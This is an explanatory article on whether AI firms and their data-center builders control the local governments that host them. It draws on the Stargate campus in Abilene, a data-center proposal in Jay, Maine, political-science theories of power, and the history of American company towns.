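# Local political control by AI firms over the communities that host their data centers

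## What a data center asks of a town, and who decides

AI firms have local political control when they, or companies that build for them, can determine what a local government decides even where residents want something else. The question arises because AI now needs very large data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI developers train and run their models there on specialized chips, and people in the field call the chips and buildings together "compute". The town, county or township where a data center stands is its host community. In the United States, the host community's government usually has a say over the land, the permits and part of the tax bill, and sometimes over the water or power as well.

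### One campus in figures

Abilene, a city of about 126,000 people in west Texas, hosts the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion building program of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and public filings, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) that the last two of the eight buildings began running around November 1, 2026. The computers draw 824 megawatts. Cooling and lighting bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), or roughly a ninth of New York City's peak demand. The power comes from the Texas grid and from gas turbines on the site.

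The campus covers 1,100 acres and will have up to about four million square feet of floor space, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). Its cooling system needs little water because it recirculates the same liquid in a closed loop. Oracle expects each of the eight buildings to need about 12,625 gallons a year to maintain the loop, for a total close to the annual use of one average American household. That estimate excludes water used by the workforce and any used by power plants. Other designs need far more water. In Frederick County, Maryland, local government and a developer have planned a reclaimed-water system that could supply up to 5.3 million gallons a day for cooling.

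Most of the money goes into equipment. *Project Radiance* (2025), from the city's business-recruitment body, the Development Corporation of Abilene, puts the investment at $47 billion, while Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion. The corporation promised 400 permanent direct jobs, at least 50 per building, which comes to more than $100 million per job at its own investment figure. Oracle's 2025 fact sheet listed nearly 1,700 permanent jobs, but that included a nearby expansion, and OpenAI has since dropped its plan to expand at Abilene. By August 2026 Oracle's figure was 1,000, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026).

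Construction takes many more people, with a peak of up to 9,000 workers on the Abilene site, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, an Oracle executive's account (Souders, 2026). These workers need housing. Hunt and colleagues found that average rent in Abilene had risen nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and that more than 100 incoming students at a local university had no housing. The city already had a housing shortage before the workers came, so the data center is not the whole cause.

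### The parties to a deal

A large AI campus rarely belongs to a single company. In Abilene the parts fall out as follows.

| Party | What it does | In Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Trains and runs AI models on the chips | OpenAI |
| Cloud company | Owns the chips and sells their use | Oracle |
| Project developer | Builds the data center | Crusoe |
| Landowner | Holds the site and leases it out | Lancium |
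| Utility and grid operator | Deliver electricity from outside | The Texas grid, which ERCOT runs |
| City | Annexes land, grants permits, taxes property | City of Abilene |
| County | Taxes property, maintains county services | Taylor County |
| School district | Taxes property for schools | Abilene Independent School District |
| Development corporation | Recruits companies and brokers incentives | Development Corporation of Abilene |
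| State agencies | Register buildings, issue some permits, oversee tax rules | Texas comptroller, Texas licensing department |

Three companies stand between OpenAI and the city council. Lancium leases land to Crusoe, Crusoe builds for Oracle, and Oracle's chips serve OpenAI. The city and county first made their tax agreements with Lancium and later widened them to include partners such as Crusoe. When the Development Corporation of Abilene entered the project for a state award, its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025) credited Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle but not OpenAI.

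Other companies often build the data centers that AI firms use. In its April 2026 review, Epoch AI counted seven Stargate sites, which companies such as Vantage, Related Digital and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy are building. In August 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported a much larger arrangement of the same kind, with OpenAI as the tenant, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Sometimes it is even harder to tell from the name on the contract who is involved. In Texas, the City of Bryan (2025) signed a tax agreement for a data center with RELLIS Campus Data and Research Center, LLC (Phase 2), which had leased its land from the Texas A&M University System.

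"Control by AI firms" must sometimes mean control that somebody else exercises for them. A project developer may press a county for speed because its tenant needs the chips running by a certain month. But the landowner has its own reasons to press, and would do so for any tenant. After OpenAI dropped its Abilene expansion, Microsoft partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site, where the land, substations and tax agreements were already in place. Showing that an AI developer controls a host community therefore requires tracing a project's demands back to that AI developer, not just showing that the project got what it wanted.

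### What a local government can do

Zoning is the best-known local power. A zoning ordinance divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If a data center falls under a permitted use, the owner can build "by right", meaning staff check the plans against the rules and no elected body votes. If the ordinance requires a special use permit, the applicant must go before a planning commission or council at a public hearing, and officials can refuse or attach conditions. Many codes did not mention data centers until recently. *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for local officials, reviews 42 local measures, 33 of which date from 2026. Twenty-three were zoning ordinances, many of which reclassified data centers as industrial or required special permits.

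Fourteen of the 42 were moratoria, which temporarily halt new data center applications or approvals. Councils nearly always say they need time to write rules because the code does not define data centers. Seattle's moratorium runs through June 2027.

Cities can also annex land from the surrounding county, which brings it under city taxes, services and rules. Abilene annexed more than 800 acres of Lancium's land in 2021. Some towns own a water system or an electric company, which makes them suppliers as well as regulators. El Paso's agreements for a data center, for example, include one with the public board that runs the city's water utility. Local governments can also take private land for public use, with compensation, under the power of eminent domain. Frederick County has agreed to use this power, at the developer's expense, if neighbors refuse to sell strips of land that the project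 needs.

What companies most often ask of a government is lower taxes. A tax abatement is an agreement not to collect part of a property tax for a set number of years. If a campus adds $10 billion of taxable value in a county with a tax rate of 0.5 percent, the ordinary bill would be $50 million a year. An abatement of 85 percent, the share that Hunt and colleagues report for Abilene, would reduce it to $7.5 million. The value of an abatement also depends on which property it covers. Marysville, Ohio, exempts each new building from real property tax for 15 years. Festus, Missouri, leaves the buildings taxable and abates the tax on personal property, which in a data center is mainly computers.

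A payment in lieu of taxes, also called a fee in lieu, is a negotiated annual sum that replaces the ordinary property tax bill. In Festus, the developer pays nothing on its equipment for five years, then 5 percent of the normal tax for ten years, then 25 percent for another ten. It also owes the city $40 million in community payments over the first decade. In Warrenton, Missouri, which had 8,429 people at the 2020 census, the city takes legal title to the equipment and leases it back to the developer. This makes the equipment exempt from tax, and the developer pays most taxing bodies a quarter of what it would otherwise owe. Warrenton will issue $85 billion in bonds for this arrangement.

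With both devices, local governments give up revenue in exchange for a project, and sometimes for a say in it. Phil Crowley, the Taylor County judge (in Texas, the elected head of county government), told a public meeting that an abatement is "the only way you're going to have any authority" over a data center, as KTTZ's *Panel tackles persistent concerns around Abilene's AI boom* (2026) reports. Texas counties have much less authority over land than cities do, so the county attaches conditions to a tax contract instead. Crowley's argument fairly describes the county's weak position, but a company willing to pay its full taxes could decline the contract and its conditions.

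Local governments can also bargain away later decisions. An agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, exempts the developer from ordinances the city adopts after approving the project, unless the developer chooses to accept them.

### Whose powers these are

Unlike a state, a town has no powers of its own under the US Constitution, which does not mention local government. States create cities and counties, delegate powers to them and can narrow or withdraw those powers. Many states grant larger cities "home rule", a broad authority to act unless state law forbids it, while counties often have only the powers granted by statute.

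Texas closely regulates the tax abatements that cities and counties can offer. The *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act* bars a city or county from signing one until it has adopted guidelines and passed a resolution to take part. The guidelines lapse after two years unless the governing body renews them, according to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. State law also caps an abatement at ten years. KTTZ reports that Taylor County's lasts 20 years, presumably because the abatement periods for different phases of the campus start at different times, as they do in El Paso.

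The same state law bars Texas school districts from granting abatements, so they have no part in the negotiations and collect tax on the full value, according to The Olney Enterprise, a local newspaper covering another proposed project. *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), a forecast by the consultant The Perryman Group, put the yearly gain in property tax at maturity at $166.7 million for Abilene's school district, $21.6 million for the city and $20.2 million for the county. The city and county, which negotiated the tax terms, together stood to receive much less than the school district, though the city's gain is still a sizable share of its budget.

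States also make decisions without local consent, and can either protect a town from a project it does not want or override its refusal. In 2025 Kansas passed a 20-year exemption from state and local sales taxes for data centers costing more than $250 million, which spares the company local taxes without a local vote. Maryland's highest court stopped a Frederick County referendum on land set aside for data centers, holding that voters cannot put zoning ordinances to a referendum. New York's governor, by contrast, imposed a statewide moratorium on permits in July 2026.

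### The order of events

Projects differ, but most go through roughly these steps.

1. Site search. The project developer looks first for electricity. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, calls power the dominant constraint on siting, with fiber-optic connections close behind. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, describe a search that is often secretive and that sets states and towns against each other.

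2. Land options. The developer pays landowners for the right to buy at an agreed price within a set period. These are private contracts, and no public body votes on them.

3. Utility request. The developer asks the utility how much power it can deliver, and when. Electrical work can run well ahead of everything else: the first substation on Lancium's land dates from 2022, two years before crews cleared ground for the data centers.

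4. Incentive talks. Company representatives meet the development corporation and local staff, usually under a code name and often under a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which officials promise not to reveal the project's details or the company behind it. Officials may know little about the industry at this stage. In Oracle's *'Mid-Sized and Mighty'* (2026), an interview, the head of Abilene's development corporation recalls that asking questions after the first call mostly showed "how much was unknown" about data centers of this size. Goetzel and colleagues find that officials often have to hurry through talks on power, permits and tax, with benefits for the community added at the end.

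5. Public announcement. This is where most residents first hear of a project, or first learn its real size. Abilene's public had known of a two-building, $3.4 billion plan before the city's partners announced the approval of an expansion to eight buildings in March 2025. The release from the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) identified the landowner and the builder, and added that the companies involved had yet to announce the tenants formally.

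6. Hearing. Residents can now speak on the record. The abatement policy of the City of Grand Prairie (2026), in Texas, puts the public hearing third, after the company has filed its plans and city staff have modeled the finances; the council's vote on the agreement comes next. Where a data center is a by-right use and the company wants no abatement, there may be no hearing on the project at all.

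7. Permits. Local and state offices check construction plans, generators and emissions. Their files can be more informative than the announcements. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) entry from December 2025 listed a ninth Abilene building of 738,382 square feet, at an estimated $6.3 billion, two months before work was due to start.

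8. Construction. Abilene's first building went from land clearing to full operation in about 16 months.

By the time of the hearing, the officials who will vote have often spent months negotiating the terms, and residents are seeing them for the first time. Protesters outside the Abilene meeting where Crowley spoke objected to this, and one carried a sign against "backroom" deals. By then the company has also paid for options and engineering studies, and may have promised a tenant a date, so a refusal at the hearing costs it far more than a refusal at the first phone call would have. Goetzel and colleagues think that competition among firms for sites with good power connections has given communities some new leverage. One local official told researchers at the Federation of American Scientists that governments should decide whether they want data centers, where and on what conditions, before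 any developer arrives. Governments can do this through zoning rules and moratoria, which move the public debate ahead of the negotiations.

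## What counts as political control

Governments often do what companies ask. Officials may agree with the company, have consented in exchange for something, or believe the consequences of refusing would be too severe. The meeting minutes can look the same in each case, so telling these reasons apart requires asking what would have happened otherwise.

### Four terms and a test

A firm with political control can settle a decision against residents' wishes, while a firm with influence can only make its preferred decision more likely, and the government can still refuse and bear the consequences. The data center industry had influence over the standards that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said would hold developers accountable. Shapiro had aides consult Amazon while they drafted the standards, and emails obtained for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gov. Josh Shapiro’s admin consulted with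 Amazon and data centers* (2026) show that the industry helped shape the final version, but only to a limited extent.

A government is fiscally dependent on a taxpayer when losing that taxpayer's revenue would force it to cut spending or raise taxes. Dependence alone is not control, because the firm may ask nothing of the town, but it does make refusing the firm expensive. Capture is a pattern in officials' decisions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A captured planning board may approve whatever a firm proposes without being threatened, because its members have come to see the firm's interests as the town's.

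To tell control from influence, it helps to ask whether a decision would change if the firm's wishes changed, and whether it would change if the residents' wishes did.

| If the firm had wanted otherwise | If residents had wanted otherwise | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Decision stays | The firm controls it |
| Decision changes | Decision changes | The firm has influence, or the two sides struck a bargain |
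| Decision stays | Decision changes | The government follows its residents |
| Decision stays | Decision stays | Something else settles it, such as state law or the officials' own convictions |

Every approval depends on the firm in a trivial sense, because the firm can withdraw its application. Political control depends instead on whether the government could have refused the application or held to terms the firm disliked. Residents also disagree with one another, so the answer may depend on whether one counts the neighbors, the town or the whole state. Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to infer it from similar towns, from moments when one side changed its mind, or from records of who asked whom for what.

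### Contests in the open

The test's basic idea appears in the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which defines one person's power over another as the extent to which the first can get the second to do something they would not otherwise do. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl argued that to show that a small group runs a city, one must find a fair sample of important decisions on which the group's preferences clash with other people's, and show that the group regularly wins.

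Dahl tried this in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and traced who had started proposals that succeeded, who had blocked other people's proposals and whose proposals had failed. Different people had influence in each area, and few apart from the mayor had influence across areas. Business leaders were one group among several, and they often lost or did not take part.

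G. William Domhoff restudied New Haven in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and concluded that business leaders and Yale University had shaped the redevelopment program before the mayor took it up. If Domhoff is right, Dahl started his analysis too late in the process. A study of a data center that starts at the public hearing could make the same mistake, because the company and the town staff may have already settled the terms.

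### Matters that never reach a vote

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a group exercises power through open decisions and also by keeping public debate to questions that cannot hurt it. Their example is a professor who plans to attack a policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing, for fear of seeming disloyal or standing alone. A record of the meeting would show no conflict. They called such outcomes nondecisions.

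Power that keeps issues from being decided is hard to prove. Raymond Wolfinger, who had worked on the New Haven research, pointed out in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that there is no end to the things a city does not do, and that researchers had no agreed way to identify which of these omissions power explains. Bachrach and Baratz had already conceded in *Power and Poverty* (1970) that an observer who can find no conflict, open or hidden, should presume consent.

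In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson studied political inaction by comparing two neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar smoke. East Chicago, which had several large steel companies, passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. The company had hardly fought the idea. Its executives listened politely to complaints and took no position, and Crenson concluded that its reputation for power was enough to suppress the issue. In interviews with leaders across 51 cities, he also found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where people thought industry was powerful.

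Two cities can differ in many ways besides their number of employers, and people in Gary may have cared more about steel jobs than about clean air. Steven Lukes, defending Crenson in *Power* (1974), replied that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, assuming that cleaner air need not mean unemployment. If it does, Gary's residents may have made a grim choice to stay silent.

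John Gaventa went further and studied people who no longer press demands they have good reason to make. *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) follows an Appalachian valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British company acquired most of the land in the late nineteenth century. Gaventa argued that repeated defeat taught residents not to challenge the company, and that over generations many came to accept its view of things. He looked in the historical record for times when the company's hold loosened or outside help arrived, and asked whether people then spoke up. This is better evidence than silence alone, but it cannot show what any particular person believed. James C. Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that people in such places often know their interests well and keep quiet out of caution.

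### Investors who can go elsewhere

A firm may also get its way without lobbying. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in any market economy, because firms decide where to invest and whom to employ while voters blame officials when jobs disappear. Officials cannot order a firm to invest, so they must offer it incentives, and they learn to avoid policies that would discourage investment. This argument does not explain why business influence changes over time. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business lost one regulatory fight after another from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, though its role in the economy had not changed. Public attention is part of the explanation, since Pepper Culpepper has found that corporations have more influence on issues that few voters follow.

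Paul Peterson applied a related idea to cities in *City Limits* (1981). A city cannot stop people or capital from leaving, so it competes for them by favoring projects that add to the tax base and avoiding policies that redistribute income. Peterson treated growth as good for the whole city. Critics such as Clarence Stone answered that some residents win and others lose, and that someone has to build the coalition that presents a project as good for everyone.

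Data centers are a particularly hard case for Peterson's model. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, points out that a threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want the investment. Residents who expect few jobs and want the project gone have little reason to fear it. The firm's leverage therefore depends on whether officials or residents make the decision.

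Harvey Molotch's *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976) describes a coalition of landowners, developers, bankers, local newspapers, utilities and friendly officials who disagree about much else but stand to gain from more intensive use of land. Suburbs are the main counterexample. William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners, worried about the value of their houses, dominate many local governments and often vote growth down. A growth coalition would also welcome a warehouse or a car plant on the same land, which is another reason not to credit its victories to an AI developer.

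### A mill town and a governor's veto

Jay, a town of about 4,600 people in western Maine, lost its largest paper mill in 2023. The closure erased a fifth of its tax base, according to *No Free Ride* (Schmidt 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, which favors building data centers with conditions. JGT2 Redevelopment bought the mill that year. After a plan to make wood panels there collapsed, JGT2 proposed a $550 million data center, which Sentinel Data Centers of New York would operate. The trade directory Baxtel lists it as a colocation center, which rents space to other companies (*Sentinel*). No AI developer publicly took part in the deal.

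Tony McDonald, who led the project for JGT2, told the town's Select Board that the center would support 125 to 150 permanent jobs and use less than 1 percent of the water the mill had once used. He asked the board for a letter supporting an exemption from L.D. 307, a bill in the state legislature that would have stopped permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board approves town meeting warrant, backs data center plan* reports that the board agreed by four votes to none, with one member abstaining because he wanted to learn more first.

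The legislature passed the bill on April 14, 2026, without the exemption. O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* describes what happened next, based on emails that the Bangor Daily News obtained from the town. The next day, McDonald sent the town manager a draft letter in favor of a veto. He wrote that he had just been asked for letters from the town and county to give Governor Janet Mills "cover". The town manager quickly returned a letter signed by the selectmen. Mills vetoed the bill later that month. In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she supported a temporary moratorium in principle and said she would have signed this one with an exemption for Jay, citing "strong local support". The legislature failed to override the veto.

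Jay's government had little to decide, because the town manager had said that the project would need no local approval under existing land use rules. The letters were therefore the town's main contribution. Other Maine communities found ways to refuse data centers. Lewiston and Wiscasset halted proposals after a public outcry, The Maine Monitor reports, and Brunswick passed a 180-day ban in June, according to the Bangor Daily News. In August, Jay's residents filled a Select Board meeting to oppose a solar farm planned partly on the mill property, and two speakers suggested a moratorium on solar development, The Maine Monitor reports. The meeting makes fear an unlikely reason for residents' earlier quiet about the data center. It is weaker evidence that they wanted the data center, which had stalled by then.

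The governor's decision settled the matter. She said she would have signed the moratorium bill if JGT2 had given up the project. She might also have signed it if Jay had objected, since she gave local support as her reason, although the state chamber of commerce also wanted a veto. The case therefore looks like influence rather than control if the town's wishes are the test. That description seems harder to defend for the state as a whole, because majorities in both chambers had voted for the moratorium and one project outweighed them.

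The emails weaken the evidence of local support, because a letter drafted by a developer doesn't reliably show what a town thinks. A spokesman for Mills replied that seeking local views on a bill is standard practice, and that the letters added to the public record because the legislature had held no hearing on the moratorium. Seth Berry, a former legislator whose ratepayer group backed the ban, called the Jay project a "flimsy pretext" for a veto driven by developers. But the board had already backed the project at a public meeting, and McDonald's wording suggests somebody on the governor's side wanted the letters as much as he did, so the developer and the governor were helping each other. All three candidates to succeed Mills said they would have signed the ban, so JGT2's success depended on who held the office.

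### Can a welcome deal be control?

Under Dahl's definition, a deal that officials and most residents want cannot demonstrate control, because no one's opposing wishes were overridden. Brian Barry's *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980) similarly describes people who get what they want because others already want it as lucky rather than powerful. Keith Dowding later argued that business is systematically lucky, since officials so often want its investment anyway.

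Gaventa's argument points the other way. People who have lost their main employer may welcome almost any replacement, and their consent then reflects how few choices they have. This describes part of Jay's position, but it does not make JGT2 the controlling party. The company profited from a need it had not created, since it bought the mill after it closed and had paid the town nothing that the town depended on.

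The better reason to worry about a welcome deal is its effect on later decisions. Residents may change their minds after ten years of noise or a broken promise, and by then a contract may exempt the site from new ordinances, as the one in DeKalb, Illinois, does. The town's budget may also depend on the site by then. McDonald told the Select Board that the taxable equipment in a data center is typically worth 1.5 to two times the cost of construction. On a $550 million project in a town the size of Jay, that could recreate the reliance on one taxpayer that made the mill's closure so painful. Raymond Vernon's work on multinational companies suggests a partial remedy, since a firm that has invested in a site cannot easily leave. Either way, consent at the signing settles the matter only for that day, so one has to ask the two questions again once the building is running.

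### The project since the veto

The project was saved from the moratorium but was not built. Sentinel withdrew in June, before a groundbreaking tentatively set for July, and has not publicly explained why. McDonald and others have pointed to political resistance in Maine. Schmidt's August memo still described Jay as having "secured" the investment.

*Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026) reports that JGT2 applied for new state permits in November and describes the project as an AI data center. The operator is unclear. A headline on Baxtel's page again names Sentinel as the partner, but the page still lists the project as withdrawn. The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects* reports that JGT2 plans an open house for residents on December 10.

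JGT2 still wants its data center, but state politics have moved against the company. A day after the applications, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). In early December a state panel recommended rules that would remove several of the incentives developers often seek (Shepherd 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). The Maine Data Center Advisory Council, which Mills created after vetoing the data center ban, must deliver its final report to the governor and legislature by January 29, 2027. Pingree, who said she would have signed the ban, will be governor when the report arrives.

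## Company towns and what they did to local government

In a company town, the main employer also owned the housing and services or held the public authority. Jay, Maine, relied on one paper mill for a fifth of its tax base, but its residents still elected their own Select Board. Company towns are the best-documented cases of American firms governing the places where they operate, so they are a useful standard for judging what AI firms do in host communities.

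### Pullman, Illinois

In 1880 George Pullman's company, which made railroad sleeping cars, bought about 343 acres of low-lying pasture south of Chicago for a new factory. By 1882 it had built 2,200 houses and tenements for its workers. It also built a church, schools, a hotel, a market hall and an arcade with shops and a theater. The company owned all of it, including the streets. It sold residents gas, water and heat, and it piped their sewage to a company farm that grew vegetables for sale.

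Pullman did not want a city government for his company town. *The New Corporate Enclaves* (2026), a brief by the legal scholar Brian Highsmith for the progressive think tank the Roosevelt Institute, quotes his reply to a reporter who asked about one. As long as one association owned the town, Pullman said, there was "little necessity of agitating the subject of its control". The town lay in the village of Hyde Park, which Chicago annexed in 1889, so residents could vote in city elections while still renting from their employer.

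In 1894 the Pullman company cut wages during a depression but did not lower rents. Its workers went on strike, railroad workers across the country refused to handle Pullman cars, and President Grover Cleveland sent federal troops. Illinois's attorney general, Maurice Moloney, then asked the courts to revoke the company's charter. At that time a corporation had only the powers its charter granted and those it needed to carry them out. Pullman's charter let it make and operate railway cars and hold the real estate necessary for that business, and Moloney argued that running a town exceeded those powers.

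On October 24, 1898, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the Pullman company in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*, with three justices dissenting. The company's lawyers had argued that nobody could have recruited skilled workers to empty land without housing them. The majority disagreed because the site was on a railway line a few miles from Chicago. It reasoned that private builders and shopkeepers would have come if the company had left them room, and that the state would have provided schools. The court let the company keep its downtown office building and go on selling liquor on its trains, but held that a town owned entirely by one corporation was "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". The company sold its houses over the following decade.

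A state would be very unlikely to win the same case today, because modern incorporation laws generally let a company pursue any lawful business. Even in 1898, the justices accepted that a mine or sawmill in a remote place might have to house its workers, and many coal operators fit that exception.

### Life in a coal camp

Mines have to be where the coal is, and much of it lay in places with few houses. Lawrence Boyd, an economist at the University of Hawaii, reports United States Coal Commission data from the early 1920s showing that 65 to 80 percent of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rockies lived in company towns. In most of the Midwest, where towns already existed, the share was 10 to 20 percent.

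A miner's lease usually lasted only as long as the job, and the company could often end the lease with five days' notice. Many leases barred anyone but employees from living in or entering the house, and some let the company make rules for the roads leading to it. Companies used these rights most during strikes, to evict strikers. Some also turned away peddlers and deliveries from independent stores, which left miners to buy from the company's store.

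Public office often meant little in company towns. Gary, West Virginia, which U.S. Steel built, had no city government. According to *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023), the superintendent of the local coal company served as an unelected mayor and could evict residents. In Logan County, also in West Virginia, mine owners paid the sheriff to assault union sympathizers.

### An election inside the fence

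In Huerfano County, Colorado, coal companies went further and took over a public election. Union miners had been on strike since September 1913, and the local Republicans ran in 1914 on a "law and order" platform, which voters understood as opposition to the strike. That July the county commissioners, all Republicans, made the coal camps separate voting precincts. All but one had boundaries that followed the companies' fences and property lines. These details come from the Colorado Supreme Court's decision in *Neelley v. Farr* (1916).

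The polling places were in company buildings, and the companies kept the voter registration lists in their offices. Every election official was a company employee except one saloon keeper, who was the sheriff's business partner. Guards let Republican candidates enter the camps freely but kept out nearly all Democrats. On election day, federal soldiers had to escort E. L. Neelley, the Democratic candidate for sheriff, into one camp so that he could watch the poll. Company employees gave voters who could not read English a card printed with a large R. The voter slid the card down the ballot until it matched the first letter of "Republican" and put a cross there.

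The official count gave the sitting sheriff, Jeff Farr, 2,553 votes to Neelley's 2,224. In the seven closed precincts at issue, Farr led by 631 votes out of 723. In the rest of the county, Neelley led by 302.

Neelley's side could not identify enough individual fraudulent votes to change the result. The Colorado Supreme Court, with two justices dissenting, threw out every vote in the seven precincts anyway, reasoning that votes changed by fear cannot be counted. It removed Farr from office, declared Neelley sheriff, and gave three other county offices to their Democratic candidates. The companies had defended the closed camps as an "industrial necessity". The majority answered that land lost its private character for election purposes once it became a public precinct.

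This meets the test for political control because the county government followed the companies even though most voters outside the camps had chosen someone else. The companies needed elected commissioners to draw the boundaries for them. The remedy did not come until 19 months after the vote, and it discarded the ballots of miners who had voted honestly along with the rest.

### A sidewalk in Alabama

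Chickasaw, Alabama, a suburb of Mobile, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. It had streets, sewers, houses and a block of shops that anyone could enter from the highway. The company paid a deputy sheriff to serve as the town's policeman. When Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, offered religious literature on the sidewalk near the post office, company managers told her she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, and the deputy arrested her for trespassing.

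In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Grace Marsh's trespassing conviction for handing out religious literature in Chickasaw, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. Justice Hugo Black wrote that if the residents had owned all the houses and sidewalks together, their municipal government could not have banned the literature, and he saw no reason why a single owner should have more power over them. The more an owner opens property to the public for the owner's own advantage, he wrote, the more the rights of the people who use it limit the owner. Justice Stanley Reed objected in dissent that the ruling let people stay on private land against the owner's will to spread their religious views.

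*Marsh* protected speech in company towns but gave residents no say in who ran them. It also applies only to places that function like towns. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), the Court declined to apply it to a shopping center, and a fenced data center closed to the public is even less like a town.

### The company town as a form of government

Highsmith argues that scholars have studied company towns too much as workplaces and too little as governments. Most of these towns had no municipal charter, and so no mayor, council or elections. They still had highly organized rules on matters such as alcohol, speech and union activity. Companies enforced these rules through private law, by firing workers who broke them and then evicting their households. Public officials became involved at the end, to uphold the contract or remove a trespasser.

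In Highsmith's account, a company town is a place where the governing authority does not resist what the company wants. A firm can achieve this by displacing public government, as Pullman did, or by taking one over. Legal History Blog's *Highsmith on Governing the Company Town* (2025) summarizes the archival article in which Highsmith connects Pullman with Disney's self-governed district in Florida. Highsmith has since added Starbase, the Texas city that SpaceX employees voted to create. In Highsmith's view, the main purpose has shifted from controlling the workers who lived there to avoiding taxes and passing costs on to others, though the older owners cared about those things too.

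The definition does not depend on housing or a company store, so it can apply to a data center. But friction may also be missing because residents and the company agree, so one still has to ask whether residents could have refused. The history is also not a simple move from private rule to public rule. Huerfano's coal companies were running public elections in 1914, two years before the court stopped them and long before Disney had a district.

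Highsmith also points to annexation as a remedy. Chicago could once absorb a company's enclave this way, but American courts and legislatures have since made it harder for central cities to annex territory.

### What coal did to county governments

Court cases and scandals show only what some companies did. In *Company Towns* (2025), Elizabeth Mitchell Elder set out to measure whether local governments ended up weaker across the coal regions of Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia.

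Elder gives several reasons why a coal company would want a weak government. Companies in most industries can get officials to accommodate them by threatening to leave. A coal company cannot move its coal, so it has more reason to control the local government directly. It was also usually the only large taxpayer, so it would pay most of the cost of any new public service. If it built a school itself, it could decide what the school was like. A small government also protected the company if an unfriendly official won an election, because that official would have few staff to assess its property or enforce rules against it.

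Companies therefore often built on land outside any municipality. Where they could not avoid local government, they influenced tax assessments, ran their managers for office and, in some places, bought votes.

Elder's first test compares 22 counties where coal mining grew suddenly with 280 others in which coal never employed more than 5 percent of the labor force. In the 22 counties, mining's share of the labor force rose from less than 5 percent to at least 20 percent between one census and the next, and it later reached at least 40 percent. In Harlan County, Kentucky, coal employed 19 people in 1910 and 5,267 in 1920, when they made up 69 percent of workers outside farming.

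Elder counted local government workers, such as clerks, police officers and assessors, in census records. The count excludes teachers because the records do not separate public school teachers from those whom companies paid. Elder used the coal-free counties to predict the number of government workers in each county from its state, population and year, then measured how far the actual number was above or below the prediction. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Elder compared how that gap changed in the coal and coal-free counties after coal arrived. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without coal. Nobody can observe that directly, but the groups showed no sign of diverging in the two decades before coal arrived.

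Afterward, government in the coal counties grew more slowly. Over the first forty years, the effect was about one standard deviation, or roughly 25 fewer government workers per 100,000 residents. Two Pennsylvania counties, Berks and Lancaster, differed by about that much in 1900. Each had about 159,000 people, but Berks had 117 local government workers and Lancaster had 156. After about forty years, the coal counties had mostly caught up.

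That design covers only 22 coal counties, and it cannot test taxes or spending because officials did not collect those figures often enough. It also leaves open whether companies chose places where government was already going to stay small. Elder's second test therefore uses every county in the six states and measures coal by how many tons lay underground. Economists call this tonnage an instrument because it strongly predicts how much mining a county will have, but no company or official chose it. The approach works only if coal in the ground affects government solely through mining. Coal country tends to be hilly and remote, and rugged terrain could have affected government in other ways, but Elder found that the link between coal and ruggedness disappears after accounting for differences between states.

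| Outcome | While coal was dominant (to 1940) | After the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Local government workers | 11 percent fewer | Only slightly fewer |
| Property tax revenue | 10 percent lower | Lower by a similar amount |
| Local government spending | No estimate reported | Lower |

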